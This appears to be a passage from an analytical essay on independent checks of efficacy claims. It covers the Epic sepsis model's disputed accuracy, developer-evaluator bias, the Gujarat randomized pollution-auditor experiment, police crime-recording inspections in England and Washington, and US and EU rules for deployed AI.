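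The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. About 7% of all stays involved sepsis, so the alerts caught roughly a third of the cases. The model's defenders replied, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Few vendors offer such an estimate of what would have been missed without their product, but it comes to only about 7% of the stays with sepsis.

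Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions could count as correct when they only reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, and such predictions are of little help to the doctor.

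A later study measured how the model's score depended on when it made its predictions. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the model scored 87% when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. A vendor could truthfully publish any of these figures, although 53% is barely better than chance.

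Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, relied less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then compared both versions across 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The table's range for earlier outside studies comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

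| Source of the figure | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Original | 76–83% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | 63% |
| Range of earlier outside studies | Original | 47–83% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | 65–84% |
| Epic | Revised | 83–86% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised | 82–92% |

The vendor's claim for the revised model held up. The original model's results varied so much between hospitals that anyone free to choose the site could have reported either that it performed as well as Epic claimed or that it was worse than chance.

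The revised model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to 42%. The researchers disclosed the exclusion, so readers can make this adjustment.

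The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Deployers are not obliged to act on a published outside result. As of August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the revised model, but more than 100 still used the original.

In both studies, academic researchers at hospitals that used the model tested it. Their careers did not depend on Epic's sales. A hospital has less reason to make a product look good when it is checking a vendor's claim than when it is reporting on its own decision to buy the product.

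### Who runs the study

The Evolv and Epic cases came to light because someone investigated, so they cannot show how often a stake in the result changes it. Research in other fields gives a better idea. Petrosino and Soydan (2005), in *The Impact of Program Developers as Evaluators on Criminal Recidivism*, analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes to stop people from reoffending. The average effect was 0.47 standard deviations when the evaluators had created the programme and about zero when they were outsiders. An effect of 0.47 would lower a reoffending rate of 50% to about 30%.

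In education, *Do Developer-Commissioned Evaluations Inflate Effect Sizes?* (Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that studies run or commissioned by a programme's developer typically find effects about 1.7 times as large as independent studies do. If independent studies of a reading programme found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, the developer's studies would typically find about 0.34. The studies came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens research for quality, so crude design errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

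The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which reviews medical research. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

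These ratios count favourable studies, while the figures for crime and education measure effect sizes, so comparing them cannot show which field has the worst problem.

### Better delivery or biased results

Eisner compared two explanations for developers' better results in crime prevention and could not rule out conflict of interest. The "cynical view" is that people with a stake in a programme make choices that favour it, sometimes without realising. The "high fidelity view" is that developers train the staff well and make sure that everyone follows the programme.

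The second explanation is plausible for a parenting course or a reading scheme, which a tired or badly trained teacher can easily ruin, and it could account for much of the gap in education. It is a less convincing explanation for the average effect of zero in Petrosino and Soydan's outside evaluations, since it would mean that these programmes did nothing on average without their creators. But developers may have tested newer and more intensive programmes than outsiders did, so bias and delivery may not explain the whole gap of 0.47.

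Drug trials are a better test, because a pill contains the same dose whoever pays for the study. A sponsor can still improve delivery by helping patients keep taking the pill, but delivery explains less of the results than it could elsewhere. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results. Better delivery might improve the results, but it cannot explain conclusions that go beyond them.

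The sponsored studies were about as good as others at randomising patients and better at keeping them unaware of which treatment they received. The bias probably enters through choices that these safeguards do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference in results may not be bias, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising.

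Based on the drug evidence, a stake in the result probably distorts published findings to some extent, while better delivery probably explains part of the larger gaps elsewhere. A funder could distinguish between these causes by having the developer deliver the programme and an outsider record and analyse the outcomes. If the effects were still large, better delivery would be the likelier cause.

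A deployer's pilot can also make an AI system look more effective than it would be in ordinary use, because pilots often have the vendor's trainers on site and managers who follow every case. An outsider who repeated the measurement a year after this extra support ended would find out how much of the benefit remained.

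## Auditors whom the audited party does not choose or pay

NCS4, an outside laboratory, left the poor results on knives out of its public report on Evolv's scanner after an Evolv employee marked them for deletion. An outside audit may be no more reliable than self-reporting, because the client can hire a different auditor next year. It can also mislead more people, because readers give more weight to an outsider's report. The best evidence on whether different hiring rules solve this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

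### A market for lenient audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Many plants hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

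*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that plants could still shop around for a favourable report, so auditors with a reputation for leniency attracted business. If both sides agreed on the result beforehand, measuring was a waste of money. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some audits reportedly sold for 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200–300), but an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely used them.

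### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues designed a new system with the regulator and tested it in 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants in the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
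- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit.
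- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the earlier model of effort and manipulation, random assignment and the flat fee reduce b, the reward for a flattering report. The back-checks raise p, the chance of detection, and basing pay on accuracy raises F, the penalty.

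Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors, so the visits showed how they reported when they expected no check. The table's percentages are based on the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Plants | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
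|---|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| In the new system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the ordinary system, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%.

Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. For soot and other particles, ordinary auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while back-checks found readings in that range at 19%. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. This could be because some auditors never took the measurement and wrote down a number that just passes, since an auditor who only wanted to flatter the client would have no reason to hide an excellent reading.

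Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so some of the 29% may have been honest readings taken while the plant was unusually clean. But plants in the new system also knew the dates, and they had more reason to clean up for the visit. Their much smaller gap suggests that auditors misreported most of the 29%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

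### The same auditors under both systems

Auditors had to volunteer for the new system, so it could have attracted the more honest firms. To test this, Duflo and colleagues looked at the firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the honesty of the firms that volunteered cannot explain the result.

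The comparison also counts against the explanations that auditors became more careful because they knew researchers were studying them or because the higher fees gave them more resources. Either effect should have improved their work at both kinds of plant. The same auditors reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check. A regulator that looked for more honest auditors would not have addressed the main cause of the false reports.

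This test is less conclusive when it uses the difference between each auditor's reading and the back-check reading. The estimate for firms working under both systems was then similar in size to the researchers' other estimates, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only 1,118 readings had a matching back-check, while the comparison of reports used more than 13,000.

### Whether the plants polluted less

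About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

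The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A likely reason is that the regulator's penalties were much harsher for the worst polluters. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, compared with more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

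### Limits of the experiment

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, and they probably depend on one another. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. Back-checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, since plants would still hire lenient ones. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but something else may have changed at the start of that year.

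The study covered one state, mostly one industry and only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could start to collude with auditors over a longer period. The ordinary system was also so poor that almost any serious check might have improved it. About 30% of plants filed no audit report, and this share did not differ significantly between the two groups, so changing how auditors are chosen does little about organisations that avoid the audit.

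The evaluators also had a stake in the reform, because they had designed it. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that one of the investigators was an administrator at the regulator. Random assignment and standard instruments left the evaluators much less room to favour their own programme than those in Petrosino and Soydan's analysis may have had, but they had hired the colleges that took the measurements.

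### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose who audits which plant, and the plants pay a fixed price.

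The double-checking was much weaker in practice than in the experiment. 3ie reports that in 2019 officials were reading through the audit reports themselves, but nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official said that the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

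Gujarat had therefore dropped the part that showed whether the rest was working. A plant could still bribe an auditor the software had picked, and an official reading the report would see only plausible numbers. Auditors also can't be paid for accuracy without a second measurement to compare with theirs. The 80% reduction in false reports is evidence for the full package, and nobody has shown that the version adopted in 2015 has a similar effect.

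The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but changed nothing, and as of 2019 plants there only had to certify their own compliance. In August 2025 India issued national rules for environmental audits. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things, the rules require random selection of auditors but do not require anyone to publish the audits. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons and a senior official's approval. The officer could therefore correct a bribed auditor's report or override an honest one. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the environment minister was saying the process for third-party audits was complete.

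### Random auditors for Italian towns

A reform in Italy helps show the effect of random assignment without the other parts of the Gujarat package. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their town's accounts. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, a 2011 law replaced this with random assignment in each town once the current auditor's term expired. Terms ended at different times, so a researcher could compare towns that already had a randomly assigned auditor with towns still waiting for one. The other measures in the same austerity package took effect everywhere immediately, so they are less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

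*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because their capacity to raise taxes grew. The improvements lasted and were larger where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture by the mayor. These results concern the towns' finances, and no one repeated the audits to check whether the reports had become more accurate. Still, the results make it more plausible that assignment alone has some effect.

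The improvement was also larger where the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off, since a random draw can replace a biased auditor who knows the town with an impartial one who knows less.

### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues the debt often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method would explain a constant gap more naturally than one that grows with the value of the client.

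They also cite another 2011 study, in which Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff could evidently make better judgements, so lack of skill does not fully explain the poorer ratings. Neither study assigned raters at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment.

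A few large credit rating agencies should have more to lose from a bad reputation than hundreds of small audit firms. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight. American reforms have mostly let clients keep choosing who rates or audits them. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that bond issuers would pay for ratings up front. Issuers could no longer withhold the fee over a poor rating, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. In 2002 three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

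### What a back-check can and cannot test for an AI tool

Back-checks work for pollution because a second person can return to a plant's pipe or chimney days later and measure what comes out. An AI tool's effect depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can go back and measure. Duflo and colleagues had the same problem: back-checks measured how much the plants polluted, but to learn that the new system had reduced pollution, they needed the comparison group they had drawn before it began.

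Several ingredients of an efficacy figure can still be checked afterwards.

| Ingredient | Possible back-check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How staff classified outcomes | Someone else classifies a random sample of incidents from the calls and written accounts | Incidents that left no record |
| Cases credited to the tool | Someone else reads a random sample of case files to see what the tool contributed | Whether staff would have solved the case anyway |
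| Time spent on a task | Observers or computer logs time a random sample of shifts | How long the task would have taken without the tool |

The police force in the earlier example counted 400 cleared cases in which a detective had searched the plate database. If an outside auditor read 80 of those files, chosen at random, and found 12 in which the search gave the first lead to a suspect, the estimate for all 400 would be 15%, or about 60 cases, with a margin of error from roughly 30 to 90. A few weeks of reading would remove most of the exaggeration. But the auditor could not learn from the files that the police would have cleared all but 20 of the 400 cases without the cameras.

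Auditors can be paid for accuracy only on the inputs to an estimate of the tool's effect. A funder could pay them more when a second reader agrees with their classifications, although two careful readers may disagree about an ambiguous assault more often than two instruments disagree about a water sample. There is no second reading to compare with the auditor's estimate of the effect itself.

The rules on hiring and payment are easier to copy. A ministry could collect a fixed fee from every police force or hospital that uses a tool and draw the auditor at random from an approved list, though this doesn't settle who would qualify for the list. A ministry that promoted the tool should not run the draw, because it would have its own reason to want a lenient auditor. The auditor would also need time to learn how a force keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than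 a year where such learning is expensive, as in financial auditing.

The comparison group has to be chosen before the tool is deployed. Suppose a ministry buys the burglary tool for 40 similar stations, and an independent body randomly picks 20 to receive it in January while the rest wait a year. After that year, the first group reports solving 8% of burglaries and the second reports 6%, an apparent improvement of a third. The auditor then reads a random sample of files from both groups without knowing which stations had the tool. A quarter of the first group's "solved" cases do not meet the definition of solved, while all of the second group's do. Both groups therefore solved 6%, and the tool had no visible effect. Without the waiting stations, the auditor could still have corrected 8% to 6% but would have had nothing to compare it with.

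## Standing inspection and outcome data from a second source

The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, too short to learn whether a check still works once people have grown used to it. Two police systems have longer histories. In England and Wales, outside auditors have examined crime records since the early 2000s, apart from a gap of several years. Washington's police closed their internal review unit around 2013 and went without one for more than a decade.

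### Audits that stopped and started again

Police in England and Wales adopted a national standard for recording crime in 2002, and outside auditors reviewed how well each force followed it. According to the Audit Commission's *Police data quality 2006/07* (2007), the number of forces with good or excellent crime data rose from 12 in 2003/04 to 38 in 2006/07. The regular audits then ended.

James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, later raised concerns about crime figures and targets, which prompted an inquiry by a House of Commons committee. In November 2013, serving and former officers told the committee that some forces routinely manipulated their figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, a quality mark for official figures that meet its code of practice, from police crime figures. According to Full Fact's *Police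 crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014), police figures had by then been diverging from a national household survey of crime for a decade.

The committee published its findings that April. According to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), it found strong evidence that police under-recorded crime, especially sexual offences, and concluded that numerical targets gave them a reason to do so. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* (2014) reports that the committee also called the end of regular outside audits in 2007 "a mistake" and criticised the Statistics Authority for having approved the figures in 2011. By then, the figures had carried the label for about three years while no outsider regularly checked the records behind them.

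### How inspectors trace a reported crime

In 2014 the police inspectorate, then called HMIC and now HMICFRS, examined all 43 forces. In the most recent audits, each force handed over three months of incident records, and the inspectors drew a random sample. They listened to the phone calls and decided whether each caller had reported a crime under the national rules. Then they looked for a matching crime record and checked which offence the force had chosen and how long it had taken to enter the record.

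The inspectors sample violence, sexual offences and all other crimes separately, then weight the results to estimate an overall recording rate. HMIC's *Crime recording* (2014) explains that inspectors also audit crimes that a force recorded and later cancelled, because a cancelled crime, like an unrecorded one, is missing from the count.

In one case that HMICFRS describes, a woman told the police that she was receiving frightening messages from someone who had assaulted her. The force should have recorded harassment but recorded nothing.

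The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused the committee's request to take responsibility for the accuracy of the data. It argued in *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* (2014) that this would mean validating 900,000 crime records every quarter. But a sample is enough to estimate the error. HMICFRS reviewed 19,414 records for its main audits of all 43 forces between 2021 and 2025.

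| Share of reported crimes that police recorded | 2014 | 2016–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 80.5% | 89.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

In 2014 the police failed to record a third of the violent crimes reported to them. By 2023–25 they were failing to record about one in sixteen.

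Forces still differ widely. HMICFRS gives a range of 86.4% to 98.1% for 2021–25, but the lower figure is probably too high. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) lists three forces that scored lower in the 2021–22 inspections: Devon and Cornwall (84.0%), Sussex (85.6%) and Gloucestershire (86.0%). HMICFRS graded all three inadequate and audited them again, so its range seems to use their second results. Anyone evaluating a tool that Sussex used in 2021 would need the force's first result.

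### How much of the improvement inspection caused

The Office for Statistics Regulation calls the return of outside audits a key reason for the improvement. The nine forces it spoke to agreed, and several said they had overhauled their recording after an inspection. Cleveland's police, for example, rebuilt their recording teams and training, and their rate rose from 83.4% in 2018 to 96.4% in the next inspection.

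The timing also supports this view. Data quality improved while auditors visited every year, but by 2014, after several years without regular audits, police forces were failing to record a fifth of reported crimes. Recording then improved again under inspection. The early audits graded forces instead of estimating a recording rate, so nobody can say exactly how far standards fell after regular audits ended, but the widening gap between police figures and the household survey also suggested a decline.

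Changes to the recording rules explain some of the rise. From 2017, if a victim reported stalking along with another crime by the same person, police generally had to record both. Since May 2023 they have had to record only one. An officer who records only the stalking has now recorded every required crime, whereas under the old rule that would have been half of them.

However, 12.4 of the 14.3 percentage points of improvement came before the 2023 change, and the 2017 rule had made a high score harder to get. Operation Soteria, a national programme on rape investigations, began in 2021, which was also too late to explain most of the rise for sexual offences.

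Weaker targets are a more plausible rival explanation. The Home Office had dropped its national targets before the 2014 inspection, but some local ones remained, and inspectors found that they were affecting recording decisions in West Yorkshire. Many forces have since separated the staff who record crime from those who monitor performance. In terms of the earlier model, the reward for a low count fell while the chance of detection rose. HMICFRS inspected every force, so no comparison group could separate the two effects. Inspection probably caused much of the improvement, partly by pushing forces to make these other changes.

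Kent's experience suggests that a single inspection is not enough. The county's elected police commissioner asked for one before the national programme began, and an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration Select Committee Debate* (2014) said that recorded crime rose immediately afterwards. In July 2014 the Home Office announced that Kent's weaknesses "have now been addressed". But inspectors in the 2016–20 round found that Kent was recording only 83.6% of reported crimes. The rates in Devon and Cornwall and in Sussex each fell by about nine percentage points between inspections.

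### Gaming the inspection

A recording rate can become a target too. Some forces and the inspectorate, HMICFRS, told the Office for Statistics Regulation that fear of a bad grade had led some officers to record crimes just in case. One force "started 'recording everything'" after a poor result, and later had to cancel records of crimes that had not happened. HMICFRS looks for over-recording, but as of 2024 only under-recording lowered a force's grade.

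In some police forces, up to 5% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, about twice the national share. Suppose people report 10,000 crimes a year to a force that records 90% of them and makes no unnecessary records. After a bad inspection, it records 98% of them, but 5% of its records are now unnecessary. Its count rises 15%, from 9,000 to about 10,300, with no change in crime.

### What a household survey adds

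The Office for National Statistics runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people in a sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Its methods have changed little since 1981. A police commander cannot improve its results by relabelling a burglary, and a campaign that encourages victims to report crimes does not raise its count.

The survey also provides a rough check on recording. If victims reported an estimated 80,000 burglaries and the police recorded 68,000, the recording rate is about 85%. This comparison is less precise than an inspection, but it can reveal signs of a problem in years without an audit, as it did before 2014.

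The survey misses several kinds of crime:

- It cannot count homicides, because it relies on victims' answers.
- It leaves out shoplifting and other crimes against businesses, as well as drug offences and others with no individual victim.
- It does not cover people who live outside ordinary households.
- It finds too few serious but uncommon crimes, such as those involving knives, to measure them well.

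The Office for National Statistics prefers police figures for homicide, robbery and knife crime, and the survey for burglary, vehicle crime and violence in general.

Between the year to March 2020 and the year to December 2023, the survey's estimate of crime, including fraud, fell by 18%, while the police count rose by 10%. A minister could have declared the same policy a success or a failure by choosing which series to cite. The two series cover different crimes, and statisticians had not fully explained the divergence by May 2024.

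A national survey is of little use for judging a tool in one city. Suppose 2% of households are burgled each year. A local survey of 1,000 households would find about 20 burglaries, give or take nine. To measure a change in burglary to within 10%, a police force would need to survey about 38,000 households before introducing the tool and the same number afterwards. Few forces would pay for that, so hospital records or insurance claims are more likely second sources for a local tool.

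A survey can also deteriorate without any pressure from the police. In July 2022 the Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the crime survey's own quality label because fewer people were agreeing to face-to-face interviews and data had been collected over a shorter period. It had not restored the label by May 2024.

### Washington without a review unit

In December 2025, after the allegations that police leaders had pressed for lesser offences, Washington's mayor asked the city's inspector general to investigate. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General conducted 30 interviews, sent staff out with patrol officers and examined records from 2015 to 2025. Its July 2026 report describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls. The inspection tested whether the department could have caught errors, not whether past crime figures were accurate.

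Until about 2013, civilians and officers on limited duty worked in a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol command. They compared the offence on each report with the written account and could send a report back for correction. A specialist in the unit made the final decision when officers disagreed about a classification. While changing its records software, the department disbanded the unit and did not replace it. Supervisors in the districts then became responsible for checking reports, and the district commanders had to answer for the crime figures. The few central reviewers who remained mostly checked that data met the FBI's requirements.

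The department's current software allowed authorised users to change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or any notice to the officer who wrote it. Staff sometimes needed this access to correct data for the FBI. The software logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. If the logs still exist, an auditor could count how many edits moved an incident out of the nine published categories and how many moved one in. Those counts would be much better evidence of downgrading than officers' recollections.

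When the unit closed, Washington lost a routine way to check its figures. Nobody measured the city's recording rate before or after, so the closure cannot be shown to have made the figures worse. New York's police kept their internal auditors and still had problems with downgrading.

The department is creating an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics, with a branch that will audit reports and record common errors. It expected the first officers to begin checking reports in August 2026 and the branch to be fully working by the new year. In April 2026 it restricted who could edit records. The office will be independent of the patrol districts, so a district commander will have little power over it. But it will be part of the police chief's executive office, and the chief is accountable for the whole city's figures.

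The department accepted the inspector general's five recommendations, except the part that called for comparing emergency calls with crime reports. It argued that call operators are not trained in the city's criminal code, and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion from an operator on the phone. The inspector general agreed that such differences are not errors, but wanted periodic comparisons to find calls that had led to no reports or too few.

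The English method largely answers the department's objection, because inspectors listen to the call themselves instead of assuming the operator labelled the offence correctly.

### What makes a checker hard to pressure

| Checker | Answers to | What it examines | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMICFRS | Inspectors appointed by the Crown | Calls, incident logs and crime records | The public |
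| Crime registrar in an English or Welsh force | A senior officer, usually the deputy chief | The force's own records | The force, and sometimes the Home Office |
| Household survey | Office for National Statistics | Interviews with the public | The public |
| Washington's former review unit | The police department, outside patrol | Crime reports | The department |
| Washington's new branch | The police chief's office | Crime reports, but not calls | The department |

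Internal reviewers can correct a report within days, while years can pass between HMICFRS's inspections of a force. English and Welsh forces have crime registrars who make the final decision on how to record a crime, and official guidance is that forces should keep them separate from staff responsible for performance. But registrars were in place in 2014, when forces were failing to record a fifth of reported crimes. An internal reviewer can find errors and still lack the authority to make senior officers take them seriously.

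Outside inspectors can also have ties to the police. The parliamentary committee noted that some moved between the inspectorate and senior police jobs, which could make them reluctant to offend a future employer. The government replied that no inspector was a serving officer and that most had never worked for the police. Crown appointment protects inspectors from retaliation by a chief constable, but they may still want a police job later.

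Inspectors also depend on the force for the logs they sample from. Call recordings are harder to rewrite than crime reports, but a force could still fail to log a complaint made in person. The household survey avoids this problem because it collects its own data. A checker with no source of its own should at least choose the sample itself and have direct access to the original calls.

A checker should visit often enough that standards do not slip between visits, but the police should not know the exact dates. Inspections of crime recording were unannounced in 2018, according to the Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner. Inspectors examined three months of records that were already complete when they arrived, so a force had little chance to prepare. HMICFRS is now moving away from regular full audits. In 2025–27 it will concentrate on vulnerable victims and antisocial behaviour, where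 recording is weakest, and will consider a full audit of a force only if it becomes concerned. This saves money, but HMICFRS may not notice if a force's burglary records deteriorate.

A checker that cannot punish anyone can still have influence by publishing its findings. Poor public grades embarrassed chief constables into spending money on recording, whereas a poor result in an internal memo can be ignored. If the checker also publishes its method and sample size, outsiders can correct an efficacy figure that relies on the same records.

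Even a secure institution can stop doing a particular job. The police inspectorate has existed since 1856, but there was still a gap in regular audits after 2007. A legal duty to publish a recording rate every year would offer more protection, because everyone could see when a year was missing. In Washington, the department's written procedures still assigned work to the Staff Review Unit more than ten years after it closed.

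## Who can evaluate deployed AI independently today

Inspectors can measure how much reported crime an English police force records, even if its chief constable objects. But an outsider usually needs the force's cooperation to find out whether its AI tool helps solve more crimes. The main American and European rules on deployed AI mostly concern safety and people's rights, so a tool can comply with them without being effective. For example, the burglary tool described earlier could treat every suspect fairly and keep its data secure without helping police solve any more burglaries.

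### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies have a clearer duty than most deployers to consider whether a tool works. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefit compared with the existing process. The agency's chief AI officer must also set up a way to measure how well the tool works in use.

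The agency does all of this itself. The "independent" reviewer of the assessment works for the agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the tool, so the evaluation is still first-party. The rules do not require a comparison group or publication of the results. They also exempt small, short pilots, which are the best opportunity to set up a comparison. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool if it neglects these practices, but not if it follows them all and finds no benefit.

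*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the practices to a Biden-era policy and a decade of earlier advocacy, so the practices have survived a change of administration. Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline and shortly after. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 deployed tools, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. NASA had one high-impact tool and had not finished its independent review. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security gave no update, although Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photographs.

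Agencies also decide which tools the rules cover. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted their use from the duties. That may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. Classifying hiring tools is more contentious. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office told agencies in August that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact, including tools that help evaluate applicants. It reasoned that an AI tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the output.

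Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an AI summary or recommendation is likely to strongly influence who gets the job. Only a test could show whether officials review the evidence independently or mostly accept the tool's recommendation, and the classification removes the duty to run one.

### Europe and the British police

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Many public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The vendor must make the system appropriately accurate. But neither the vendor nor the deployer has to show that, for example, a tool for assessing benefit claims leads to better decisions than staff made without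 it.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. An amending regulation moved the deadline for most of these uses to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments mainly provided more time.

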